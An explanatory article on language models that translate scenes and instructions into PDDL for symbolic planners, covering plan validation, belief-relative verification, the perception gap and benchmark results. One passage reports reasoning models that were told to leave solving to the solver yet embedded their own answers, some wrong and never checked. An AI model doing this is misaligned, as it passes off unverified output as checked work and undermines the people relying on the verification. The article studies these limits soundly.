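# Language models as translators for formally checked planners

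## How does a language model feed a symbolic planner?

The main tool of automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, is the symbolic planner. This program takes a formal description of a situation, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Robots have used such programs since Shakey, the first robot with a planning component. The search was hard, but so was writing the description, which someone had to do in logical notation and largely repeat for every new task.

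Since 2023, many designs have used a language model, or a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to write the planner's formal input. A model in this role is called a translator, and also a "formalizer" or "grounder". The translator turns a scene, an instruction or a document into formal input, the symbolic planner computes a plan from it, and a third program can check the plan step by step. This check relies on the translator's description, so it does not detect a description that is well formed but false.

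### The parts of a planning problem

A classical planning problem has five parts, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, one of the first translator designs, write as a tuple ⟨S, s₀, G, A, f⟩. S is a finite set of states, s₀ the initial state, G the set of goal states, A the set of actions, and f the function that gives the next state for a state and an action. A state amounts to a set of facts. A fact is a predicate applied to named objects, such as on(towel, hob), and in any given state it is either true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot may take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For an action a whose preconditions hold in state s,

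f(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where del(a) holds the facts that the action makes false and add(a) those that it makes true. A plan is a sequence a₁, …, aₙ in which the preconditions of a₁ hold in s₀, those of a₂ hold in the state after a₁, and so on, with every goal condition true at the end.

The standard notation for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers created in 1998 so that entrants to a planning competition could work on the same problems. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file defines the predicates and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal of one task. The same domain file can be used with any number of problem files.

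Two conventions of PDDL matter when a language model writes it. The first is that predicates have "no intrinsic meaning" apart from equality, according to the manual *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*. To the planner, "flammable" means only what the actions and the initial state do with it. The second is the closed-world assumption. Green and Dolejsi's *Problem*, a reference page on the problem file, describes the initial state as a list of what is true, with everything absent from the list counting as false. PDDL has no way to write "unknown" in this list, so if a translator overlooks an object, the planner treats every fact about it as false.

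### A robot warms soup

For example, a person might tell a kitchen robot with one gripper, "Warm up the soup." The robot's camera image shows a pan of soup on the counter and a towel on the hob, which is off. The household's one safety rule is that the robot may switch on the hob only if nothing flammable is on it.

An engineer wrote the domain file in advance. It has four actions. The robot can pick up an item if its hand is empty, put down an item that it holds, switch on the hob, and heat an item that stands on the hob while the hob is on. The safety rule sits in the precondition of one of them:

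```
(:action switch-on
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (forall (?x - item)
                  (imply (on ?x hob) (not (flammable ?x))))
  :effect (hob-on))
```

In words: for every item x, if x is on the hob, then x is not flammable. The translator receives the image, the sentence and the domain file, and writes the problem file. (The hob is missing from its list of objects because the domain file already declares it.)

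```
(define (problem warm-soup)
  (:domain kitchen)
  (:objects soup towel - item
            counter - place)
  (:init (on soup counter)
         (on towel hob)
         (flammable towel)
         (hand-empty))
  (:goal (warm soup)))
```

The two files don't include the facts that the hob is off, that the soup is cold or that the soup will not burn, because under the closed-world assumption anything not listed as true is false. The planner can use these files to compute a plan of six actions, the fewest possible.

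| Step | Action | What must hold first | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (pick-up towel hob) | hand empty, towel on hob | robot holds towel |
| 2 | (put-down towel counter) | robot holds towel | towel on counter, hand empty |
| 3 | (pick-up soup counter) | hand empty, soup on counter | robot holds soup |
| 4 | (put-down soup hob) | robot holds soup | soup on hob, hand empty |
| 5 | (switch-on) | nothing flammable on hob | hob on |
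| 6 | (heat soup) | soup on hob, hob on | soup warm |

The table follows what a plan validator does. The best-known one is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe; it began as the referee of a planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order. If the preconditions of an action hold in the current state, VAL removes the deleted facts, adds the new ones and moves on. A plan that gets to the end in this way is executable, and it is valid if the goal also holds in the final state. The soup plan is valid. (Planners that come with a proof of soundness still benefit from an independent check, since, as Howey and colleagues point out, such a proof is relative to its authors' own reading of PDDL.)

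Without its first two actions, the plan has the robot put the soup on the hob next to the towel and reach for the switch. VAL rejects the plan at that action. In its simplest mode, VAL reports only the failure, but it can also give repair advice, which it derives mechanically from the failed precondition. Here it would advise making either on(towel, hob) or flammable(towel) false. Either change would satisfy the precondition, but the robot can only make the first, by moving the towel off the hob.

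And if the translator had missed the towel? Without the line (on towel hob), the same four-action plan passes, and VAL's verdict is "valid".

### Rules about the whole course of a plan

The domain file has another weakness. The planner could also have returned this plan: pick up the towel, switch on the hob, put the towel back on the hob, fetch the soup, put it on the hob too, and heat it. This plan also has six actions, and it is valid because the precondition applies only when the hob is being switched on, while the towel is in the gripper.

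Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express what the household presumably wanted. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole sequence of states and not of a single one. "Always φ", written G φ, holds if φ is true in every state of the sequence. "Eventually φ", or F φ, holds if φ is true in at least one. "φ until ψ", or φ U ψ, holds if ψ becomes true at some point and φ is true in every state before that point. For the kitchen one could write:

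- G (hob-on → ¬on(towel, hob)): whenever the hob is on, the towel is not on it.
- F warm(soup): the soup gets warm at some point.
- ¬hob-on U ¬on(towel, hob): the hob stays off until the towel is gone.

The plan that puts the towel back breaks the "always" rule after its third action. It satisfies the other two rules, including the "until" rule, which many people would accept as a fair translation of what the household wants. An engineer could also change the domain file to forbid the robot from putting flammable things on a hob that is on, but this works only if someone thinks of every action that might break the rule.

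### What the translator writes

A language model may write facts about the scene, a goal or constraint, or the planning rules, and each can contain a different kind of error.

The facts come from the image. If on(towel, hob) is wrong or missing, the file misdescribes the kitchen, and anyone standing there could see the error. The goal comes from the sentence, and it is right if it matches what the speaker meant. The goal (warm soup) looks faithful, yet the plan above ends with the hob still on, because the goal doesn't require the hob to be off (and the domain file has no action for turning it off). The rules are the predicates, preconditions and effects in the domain file. They describe how kitchens work in general, so a mistake in one affects every later plan that uses the file.

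*LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) surveys about 80 papers and sorts them a little differently. Its "task modeling" category covers the objects, initial state and goal, "domain modeling" covers the rules, and "hybrid modeling" covers systems that produce both the problem file and the domain file. The survey concludes that domains are inherently harder to construct than tasks. It groups facts with goals, which is reasonable because both go into the problem file. Separating them is better for checking whether the file is true, because facts can be checked by observation, but checking a goal requires asking the person who set it.

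### From text to cameras

In LLM+P, GPT-4 translates an English description of a task into a problem file, which states the facts and goals. A human expert writes the domain file, which states the rules, and supplies one example description with its matching problem file. A classical planner called Fast Downward then uses the problem and domain files to find a plan. GPT-4 translates the plan back into English, or the plan goes straight to a robot.

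That example was essential. Without it, GPT-4 wrote a file for a block-stacking task that looked like good PDDL but used a made-up predicate, "empty", and left out that one of the blocks stood on the table. With the example in the prompt, it wrote a file that the planner could solve. Across seven domains with 20 tasks each, Liu and colleagues recorded no successes without the example. Most of the failures that remained with it came from faulty problem files, such as ones that left floor tiles disconnected, so that no plan existed. Somebody notices an error like this because the planner finds no plan, which would not happen with the missing towel.

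Liu and colleagues also ran the system on a home robot, which had to put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away an empty soup can. The robot found the best route, which scored 22 (lower is better), against 31 for GPT-4's own plan. But the prompt stated in English where the robot and the objects were, and how far it was from the coffee table to the pantry, so the robot did not have to work out the room for itself.

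In *Vision-Language Interpreter for Robot Task Planning*, Shirai, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues (2023) considered written scene descriptions impractical for real applications and used a photograph instead. Their system, ViLaIn, has a separate module for each part of the problem file. An object detector finds the items using a list of names prepared by a human. A captioning model describes each item, and GPT-4 converts the captions and the positions in the image into initial facts. GPT-4 then writes the goal from the instruction, the objects and those facts. If the planner returns an error message, GPT-4 receives it and tries again. In one of the three test domains, robot arms slice vegetables and put them in a bowl, so the goal for a carrot is to be sliced and in the bowl.

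Later systems need fewer parts. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs. In the most direct one, a single vision-language model takes several photographs, an instruction and a domain file, and writes the whole problem file in one call. The other designs add an intermediate step, either a caption or a list of object relations. The prompt in *UniPlan* (2026), a system for mobile robots that handle objects, shows what such a call can look like. It describes the model as an expert generator of PDDL problems and supplies the instruction, the domain file and the images. The model must then write some reasoning, the initial state and the goal, in that order.

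Language models have started to write the rules as well. *PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) has a vision-language model write both the domain and problem files from a single expert demonstration, a description of the task and a list of action names, with no template for the domain. The validator then relies entirely on text that no human wrote.

He and colleagues distinguish three levels of success for a translated problem file: the file compiles, meaning its syntax is correct; the planner finds a plan for it; and the plan reaches the true goal from the true initial state. Researchers can measure the third level automatically only on a benchmark, which comes with a correct file to compare against, so a robot in somebody's kitchen can check only the first two.

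### Why the model does not simply plan by itself

Language models were first used as translators for planners because they planned badly themselves. Liu and colleagues begin with an example in which GPT-4 has to restack five blocks, with at most one block on top of any other. Its second move puts block b3 on b5, and its fourth puts b2 on b5 as well. Such errors were typical. Asked for plans directly, with an example plan in the prompt, GPT-4 found a correct one in 30% of block-stacking tasks, 50% of tasks with two-gripper robots, 25% of crate-storage tasks and none of the bartending tasks. When it translated the tasks for the planner Fast Downward instead, the success rates were 90%, 100%, 85% and 100%, respectively. The combination still solved only 20% of tasks in one construction domain and none in the floor-tile domain.

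That argument is now much weaker. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which first appeared in November 2025 and was later extended to newer models, makes a fair comparison between language models and classical planners. It uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 new tasks generated for each, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the tasks in training. The block-stacking tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in an older, widely used test set, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a task counted as solved only if the plan passed VAL. The models were compared with three strong classical planners, including two winners of the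 2023 competition, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

Corrêa and colleagues also ran every task in an obfuscated version, with random strings in place of all the names. This doesn't affect a classical planner, but it removes any hints a language model might get from words like "truck" or "drive".

| Planner or model | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
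|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The most striking result is the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead over the classical planner Scorpion Maidu depends on a single domain, Childsnack, which is about making and serving sandwiches. Gemini solved 44 tasks there and Scorpion Maidu 23, but over the other seven domains Scorpion Maidu is ahead, 211 to 201. In the planetary rovers domain, Gemini solved 16 tasks and Scorpion Maidu 31. The obfuscated test may not have been fully blind, since Gemini's reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone. But in the four it did not recognise, it solved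 only seven fewer tasks in total when they were obfuscated, so recall cannot explain much of the result. It is fair to conclude that the best models now plan about as well as the best classical planners on problems of this kind, where any valid plan will do. However, the models need clusters of graphics processors, while the planners often need only seconds on one processor core. Classical planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plans.

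All of those models started from finished, correct PDDL. When models have to plan from a picture, the evidence still favours translation. He and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL did uniformly badly when they had to produce actions directly from photographs, and much better as translators. The comparison may somewhat understate how well direct planning can work, because He and colleagues capped output at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 for reasoning. Kamale and Berenson report a smaller gap, with a success rate of 93.3% for their system and 78.3% for a vision-language model that plans by itself. A gap like that is a weak argument for translators, given how fast the gap closed for models that started from PDDL.

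The better reason to translate a task into a formal description is that plans can then be checked. Even if a model could look at the kitchen and produce six flawless actions, nobody could establish that they were flawless without a formal description to check them against. VAL needs a domain file and a problem file, but the plan doesn't have to come from a symbolic planner. In the contest, Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and threw out the ones that failed, because a language model offers no guarantee that its plans are valid. This is a reason for having the formal description more than for having the symbolic search. The search is still useful because it takes little compute. A complete planner also finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time, whereas a model's failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

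The check is useful only if the file states the problem without the answer, and translators sometimes include part of the answer. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 translations by three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before the formal program. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of cases they did some of it themselves. Usually this was redundant, because the program then computed the answer again. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) used something from the answer the model had already worked out, and 47 of those only printed that answer. Of the printed answers, 19 rested on wrong reasoning. All 19 were incorrect, and no solver had checked them.

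Most of the printed answers came from one model writing Python for one scheduling task. Models seem to do less of this when writing PDDL. On block-stacking problems in PDDL, about half of the reasoning traces contained some solving, but it made up only 4% of the text on average. Amonkar and colleagues also found that hiding the problem's actual values behind placeholders until the program ran worked much better than warnings in the prompt, removing 97% of the solving without reducing accuracy.

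## What does a proof about the planner cover when its facts come from a learned component?

A validator such as VAL checks a plan against a file but does not check whether the file is true. Researchers verifying robots built a method on this same distinction about a decade before language models wrote planning files. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) explains the idea for a general audience. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives the technical details and three worked cases.

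### Sensors, abstraction engine, agent

In the bottom layer of their systems, sensors and feedback controllers work with numbers. The top layer is a rational agent, a program that uses an explicit store of beliefs, goals and plans to choose what to do. An abstraction engine between them turns sensor readings into beliefs.

In one of the cases, a satellite's control system records the exact fuel pressure of each thruster, but the agent's decisions depend only on whether a thruster is broken. The abstraction engine has a rule that adds broken(x) to the beliefs it shares with the agent if the pressure falls below 1. The agent's plan for that belief is to switch to the other fuel line, and the engine converts this decision into valve settings.

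In the technical sense used here, an agent "believes" a fact if the fact is in its store or follows from what is there. The fact need not be true, and Fisher and colleagues describe beliefs as "probably incomplete, possibly incorrect" information.

The abstraction engine does the same job as the translator in the soup example, but it consists of about a page of hand-written rules. An engineer can read "pressure below 1" and work out when it will give the wrong answer.

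### From what happens to what the agent believes

The traditional safety property in verification is

G ¬bad,

or "nothing bad ever happens". Dennis and colleagues replace it with

G B ¬bad,

where B stands for "the agent believes". (They write □ for G.) They make the same change to properties about success, so that "something good eventually happens", F good, becomes F B good. Neither version of the safety property implies the other. A robot can believe that all is well while the kitchen burns, and it can believe in a fire that does not exist.

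They paraphrase the second formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The formula is stronger than that, because it says that at every moment the agent believes nothing bad is happening. An agent with no opinion would satisfy the paraphrase but not the formula. Under the closed-world assumption this difference disappears, because anything missing from the store counts as false, so an agent that overlooks a danger satisfies both.

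One practical reason to prove something about an agent's beliefs is that nobody has a precise model of the real world. Any model detailed enough to be useful has assumptions hidden in its code, where the people relying on the proof may never find them. The agent's choices, however, are finite. A model checker, a program that explores every possible execution of another program, can go through all of them by giving the agent every combination of beliefs that its sensors might produce.

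Fisher and colleagues also want to judge the agent roughly as one would judge a person. We call someone's behaviour safe if they took account of the information they had and competently chose the safest option. The safety case for an aircraft is usually based on the assumption that the pilot will do this, but an engineer can check whether a program does. They also care whether danger is accidental or deliberate. If a verified agent does harm, the proof rules out that it did so knowingly, so the fault must lie in its beliefs or elsewhere in the system.

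Model checking found cases that the satellite software did not handle, even though the software had already gone through simulation and physical testing. In one such case, a thruster broke again after the agent had repaired it. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases.

The comparison with people is only partly convincing, though, because drivers have their eyesight tested as well as their judgement. Fisher and colleagues accept this, and end by splitting the question of whether a system is correct into two: whether it makes only correct choices given what it believes, and how accurate those beliefs are. Their article deals with the first.

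Dennis and colleagues verify a search-and-rescue robot that looks for survivors after an earthquake. The model checker establishes that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. If its sensors miss a person under the rubble, the robot leaves and the property still holds. To prove that the robot finds the survivor, Dennis and colleagues have to assume that it believes it sees a human if and only if the two are in the same grid square, that its beliefs about its own position are correct, and that the human stays still. The proof works under these assumptions, and readers can dispute any of them because they are listed explicitly.

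### What the cruise control proof covers

The cruise control case builds on an earlier proof by Loos and colleagues. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physics, to prove that cars following one another on a motorway do not collide if each keeps a safe gap. A gap is safe if the follower would still stop behind the leader when the leader brakes as hard as possible, even if the follower first accelerates as hard as it can for a full reaction time and then brakes only gently.

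Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that respects the condition but also has aims of its own. It tries to reach the speed limit and responds to the driver's pedals, and a second version changes lanes according to the UK Highway Code. They wanted to know whether these additions could ever lead the agent to break the safety condition. Four beliefs can reach the simpler agent from the abstraction engine: that the gap is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating and that the driver is braking. The model checker tried them in all combinations, including the driver pressing both pedals at once, and established

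G (A accelerate → B safe),

where A means that the agent has just taken the action. In words, whenever the agent accelerates, it believes that the gap is safe.

To conclude that the car will not hit the one in front, one needs three statements:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Cars that accelerate only when the gap is safe do not collide | Loos and colleagues proved it |
| The agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe | Dennis and colleagues proved it |
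| When the agent believes the gap is safe, it is safe | Dennis and colleagues assumed it |

They state the assumption openly. In their tests, a small Java simulation worked out whether the gap was safe and passed the answer to the abstraction engine. If a programmer had left a term out of the distance formula, or a radar had reported the wrong gap, the model checker would have returned the same result, because the agent receives only the fact "safe".

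### When a classifier supplies the beliefs

With a radar, the assumption in the last row is modest, because engineers can test the instrument and the remaining steps are arithmetic. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider a car that relies on machine learning to interpret its cameras and must build its own model of the road and everyone on it. Engineers can still write a guard, a conventional program that simulates each proposed action against this model and blocks the unsafe ones, and they can assure the guard to a high standard. But the guard depends on the model, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can assure the model's accuracy, because the network is opaque and tests cover only a small part of the possible scenes. They acknowledge an opposing school that is more optimistic about testing and analysis. They also note that formal methods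 can verify small networks, but not networks as large as these.

One response is to confine machine learning to perception. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose this for robots at nuclear sites in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. A rational agent makes the executive decisions, and learned components do narrower jobs such as classifying images. Proofs can still cover the agent's decisions, but a classifier's mistakes can become the agent's beliefs. In their example, a rover in a waste store turns away from a waypoint because it has interpreted its sensor data as an obstacle. They suggest that the rover could show its operator the image so that a person can check the interpretation.

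The proof still shows that the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe. But the premise that its beliefs are correct now holds only in some percentage of cases, and that percentage varies with conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that *TaxiNet*, a perception network used in research on self-taxiing aircraft, estimated the aircraft's heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. An accuracy figure measured in bright light therefore can't support a guarantee about operation in the dark.

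The perception gap is the difference between what is proved about an agent given its beliefs and what is true of the agent in the world. Dennis and colleagues saw that closing it would require probabilities. As future work, they wanted to prove, for example, that if the sensors and the actions are each 98% reliable, then 97% of the time the agent never believes that it is in a bad state. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, later built an agent whose sensor inputs have probabilities attached for this kind of analysis. However, even the theorem that Dennis and colleagues wanted would only cover what the agent believes, so a further step would be needed to show how often the agent is actually in a bad state.

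Systems built on language models rest on the same premise, as some of their developers acknowledge. *SLoSa* (2026), which uses a formal verifier to train small language models as robot planners, reports safety scores that measure compliance with symbolic constraints but do not cover perception errors or physical risks that the constraints leave out. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), a vision-language model tags the objects in a scene, and the system maps the tags to classes in a formal knowledge base. The model may tag clear plastic as glass, which withstands far more heat, and the logical checks cannot detect the error.

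*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting away groceries. Its vision-language model gives a probability of 60% that the top shelf of the fridge is clear and 95% that the bottom shelf is. The usual pipeline rounds both to "true", so the robot may put the milk on the top shelf and knock a hidden jar to the floor. Azran and Keren point out that the planner worked correctly but "planned from the wrong initial state".

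### A bound on the probability of harm

A guarantee for such a system has to be conditional, and a recent one spells out its conditions well. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, let a foundation model plan repairs for a simulated rover at a moon base and treat it as completely untrusted. They prove that the rover never starts an irreversible action, such as pulling a module out of a live power unit, while one of the action's preconditions is false. This holds whatever the model proposes and however wrong the inventory is. But it holds only if actions change nothing beyond their declared effects, and if the sensors are right whenever they give a definite answer. The first condition concerns the rules and the second the facts. (The rover must also start from a small set of true facts, such as the positions of the equipment.)

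Verification researchers call this pattern assume-guarantee reasoning. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies it to neural perception by proving a property under an assumption and checking that the perception component satisfies the assumption. When nobody can prove the assumption, one can still assign a probability to its failure.

For a checked planner, three things can go wrong outside the proof. Let T be the event that the translation is wrong, R the event that the rules misdescribe the world, and E the event that execution departs from the plan. Let H be harm. Suppose that the proved property excludes harm whenever none of the three happens. Every case of harm then involves at least one of them, so

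P(H) ≤ P(T or R or E) ≤ P(T) + P(R) + P(E).

The first inequality comes from the proof. The second is the union bound, which holds whether or not the events are independent. If, for example, the translation is wrong in 5% of tasks, the rules in 1% and the execution in 2%, the probability of harm is at most 8%.

The proof reduces the probability that the plan breaks its own rules to zero, so the sum has no term for it. A better planner or a deeper proof cannot lower the other three terms.

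The assumption about the property is easy to forget. In the earlier plan that puts the towel back on the hot hob, every fact in the file is true and the robot follows the plan exactly, but the towel still catches fire. Whether we blame the property or the rules, someone has to count the fire as a failure.

The true risk can be far below the bound. The sum counts some cases twice, as when poor light causes both a missing fact and a fumbled grasp. More importantly, most errors do no harm. If the translator records a spoon on the wrong counter, the soup plan doesn't change. If it records a towel on the hob when there is none, the robot wastes some time trying to pick it up.

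Huang and colleagues measured this margin in simulated missions where each sensed value had a fixed chance of being wrong. In 5,000 missions with error rates from 0.1% to 2%, the rover took no hazardous action. It took a hazardous action in 2 of 1,000 missions at a 5% error rate and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. At 5%, a mission that depends on 20 independent readings would have a 64% chance of at least one error, so a bound that treated every error as hazardous would be hundreds of times too high. They attribute the margin to the structure of their theorem, in which a wrong reading is dangerous only if it is used to decide whether a precondition of an irreversible action holds, and their rover has only two kinds of irreversible action.

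The same margin is not a safe assumption in a kitchen, because the simulation flips values at random, whereas a vision model that misses a black towel on a black hob will probably miss it again in the next picture. Azran and Keren treat errors about different facts as independent to keep their calculations manageable, but they say this assumption is likely false in practice. The rover also takes extra measurements before doing anything irreversible, which the plain pipeline of translator, planner and validator does not do.

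### The missing towel

In the soup example, suppose that the translator misses the towel altogether. The problem file then contains this:

```
(:objects soup - item
          counter - place)
(:init (on soup counter)
       (hand-empty))
(:goal (warm soup))
```

The syntax is correct and each line is true. The planner returns a plan of four actions, two fewer than before, because there is no towel to move. VAL then goes through it:

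| Step | Action | Preconditions according to the file | Preconditions in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (pick-up soup counter) | hold | hold |
| 2 | (put-down soup hob) | hold | hold |
| 3 | (switch-on) | hold: only the soup is on the hob, and it is not flammable | fail: a towel is on the hob |
| 4 | (heat soup) | hold | hold, but the towel is starting to burn |

At step 3, VAL has to check that no item on the hob is flammable. The file lists only one item, the soup, and doesn't state that it is flammable. Under the closed-world assumption, VAL treats the soup as not flammable, so the precondition holds. The soup is warm in the final state, and VAL returns "valid". But the plan starts a fire in the real kitchen, because the file leaves out something flammable on the hob.

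The belief-relative property holds throughout, because the robot switches on the hob only when it believes that nothing flammable is on it. In Fisher and colleagues' terms, switching it on with a towel there is an accident. The property has some value afterwards, because an investigator who sees that the towel is missing from the file can look for the fault in the translator instead of the planner, but it does not protect the household.

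The same failure occurs if the translator includes the towel but leaves out either (on towel hob) or (flammable towel). A better rule, "Always, if the hob is on, nothing flammable is on it", would stop the plan that puts the towel back, but it wouldn't help here because it is true in every state that the file can describe.

Other omissions are much easier to notice, as the disconnected floor tiles were in LLM+P. Without (hand-empty), for example, the robot cannot pick anything up, so no plan exists. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes a robot that has to take a bowl hidden in a cabinet to the sink. Its vision-language model has no evidence of where the bowl is, so the robot keeps planning to go to a bowl it cannot see and never finishes the task, though it doesn't break anything.

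A missing fact blocks an action whose precondition requires something to be present, but permits one whose precondition requires something to be absent. Many safety rules require an absence, such as no towel on the hob or nobody in the robot's path. A translator's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the risk of fire. A better measure in this kitchen is how often the translator leaves out something flammable that is on the hob.

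## How accurately do vision-language models turn a scene into facts?

Researchers test this step by comparing the translator's facts with a correct list. They use several scores, and the same mistake can look mild in one and serious in another. In the soup kitchen, four facts are true at the start: the soup is on the counter, the towel is on the hob, the towel is flammable and the robot's hand is empty. A translator that misses the towel writes only two of them. Its precision, the share of its facts that are true, is 100%. Its recall, the share of the true facts that it wrote, is 50%. Many papers combine the two into F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Here, F1 is 67%.

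Another way to measure accuracy is to list every fact that the objects and predicates allow, true or false, and count how many the translator gets right. This kitchen has 12 possible facts: four about which item is where, two each about what is flammable, what is warm and what is in the gripper, and one each about the hob and the hand. The translator that misses the towel gets ten right, an accuracy of 83%. A translator that called all 12 false would still score 67%, because most possible facts about a scene are false.

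### One file or many questions

A vision-language model can extract facts from an image in two main ways. It can write the whole problem file in one pass, listing only what is true, with everything unlisted treated as false under the closed-world assumption. Or a program can list every possible fact, turn each into a question such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and have the model answer yes or no.

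The questions make the model evaluate every fact, but many questions are needed. A predicate with two arguments, such as on(x, y), needs a question for every ordered pair of objects, so doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the number of questions. The questions also cover only the objects on the program's list. If the towel is missing from the list, the model gets no questions about it.

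He and colleagues compared five designs that cover both ways and some ground in between, each with a correct domain file supplied.

| Design | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Direct | Writes the problem file in one call |
| Caption | Describes the objects, their number, positions and properties in prose, then writes the file |
| Scene graph | Lists the objects and the true facts, then turns the list into a file and adds the goal |
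| All facts at once | Names the objects, then marks every possible fact as true or false in a single call |
| Each fact separately | Names the objects, then judges every possible fact in a call of its own |

The evaluation used three sets of tasks. The oldest, from Shirai and colleagues, has ten simulated block-stacking scenes, each clean, well lit and fully visible in one image. For Blocksworld-Real, He and colleagues stacked real coloured blocks in a robotics lab, filmed them with a moving camera on a robot arm, and kept four frames for each of 102 problems. The frames include blur, odd colours and blocks that hide one another, and the plans average 12 steps. ALFRED-Multi has 150 chores in a simulated home, such as putting a clock on a desk or heating a meal in the microwave, with an average of four to six images per problem. In Blocksworld-Real and ALFRED-Multi, a single image may not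 show everything relevant, but the images for each problem together do.

Every file compiled for all five designs and both models (GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B), so the errors were in the content. Qwen did much worse on initial facts than on objects or goals. GPT-5.2 did at least about as well on initial facts as on goals, but it had trouble with complex scenes that it had to piece together from several views.

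A caption helped Qwen, and He and colleagues think the extra text makes up for its weaker perception. GPT-5.2 got its best F1 by writing the file directly. Going through every possible fact gave neither model an advantage, and judging each fact in a separate call was the weakest of the five designs. These last two results are a little surprising, because He and colleagues had introduced the exhaustive list out of concern that the other designs would miss facts.

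Recall was consistently lower than precision for objects, initial facts and goals, so the models omitted more than they invented. With one of the GPT-5.2 designs, 89% of the initial facts in the files were correct, but the files contained only 80% of the initial facts they needed. For a block that stands on the table with nothing on top of it, the file needs both (ontable x) and (clear x), but models often wrote just one. The planner then could not use the block and found no plan.

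He and colleagues expect low recall to have this result in general, and low precision with high recall to reduce only efficiency. That is reasonable for blocks, where the preconditions mostly require something to be present, but wrong for the kitchen, where omitting the towel produces a shorter plan that causes a fire.

ALFRED-Multi could not detect such an omission. He and colleagues built its correct files by working backwards from a known plan and keeping only the objects and facts that the plan needs. A towel that plays no part in the reference plan isn't in the correct file, so a translator would lose precision by reporting it and lose nothing by ignoring it.

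### Questions about blocks and questions about a home

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested the yes-or-no method against models that plan by themselves. It used two domains, each with 75 tasks split evenly across three levels of difficulty. In Blocksworld, the model sees a photorealistic image of three to six coloured blocks in columns, all in view. In the household domain, a simulated robot does chores such as sorting books, packing food and putting away toys, and sees only what is in front of it. The tasks take 3 to 15 actions.

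The yes-or-no method runs in a loop. A program queries the model about every possible fact in the first image, and the planner Fast Downward computes a plan from the answers. Before each action, the program checks with the model whether the action's preconditions hold, and afterwards whether its effects have occurred. If an answer does not match the plan, the program queries the model about every fact again and the planner computes a new plan. In the household, the program queries the model only about facts that are visible from where the robot stands, and the simulator supplies the others. The list of objects is also correct from the start, so a model cannot overlook an object such as the towel, though it can still get facts about it wrong.

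A model that plans directly gets the same images, plus the facts about hidden objects as text. It proposes either one action or a whole plan, but only the first action runs. It then gets a new image and a note on whether the action worked, and proposes again.

Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and tested the best five with four variants of each method. They also tested some closed models with the basic variants. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

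| Models | Blocksworld, questions | Blocksworld, direct | Household, questions | Household, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, average | 46% | 9% | 5% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 11% | 5% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 13% | 5% | 55% |

When answering questions, the five open models solved far fewer of the harder tasks. They solved 67% of the simple Blocksworld tasks and 24% of the hard ones. They solved 11% of the simple household tasks and almost none of the harder ones.

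The accuracy for each kind of fact helps to explain the difference. These are the figures for four models on the hard Blocksworld tasks:

| Model | Block is at the top of its column | Block is in a given column | One block is on another | Column is left of another | Column is right of another | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 100% | 99% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
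| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 97% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 36% |
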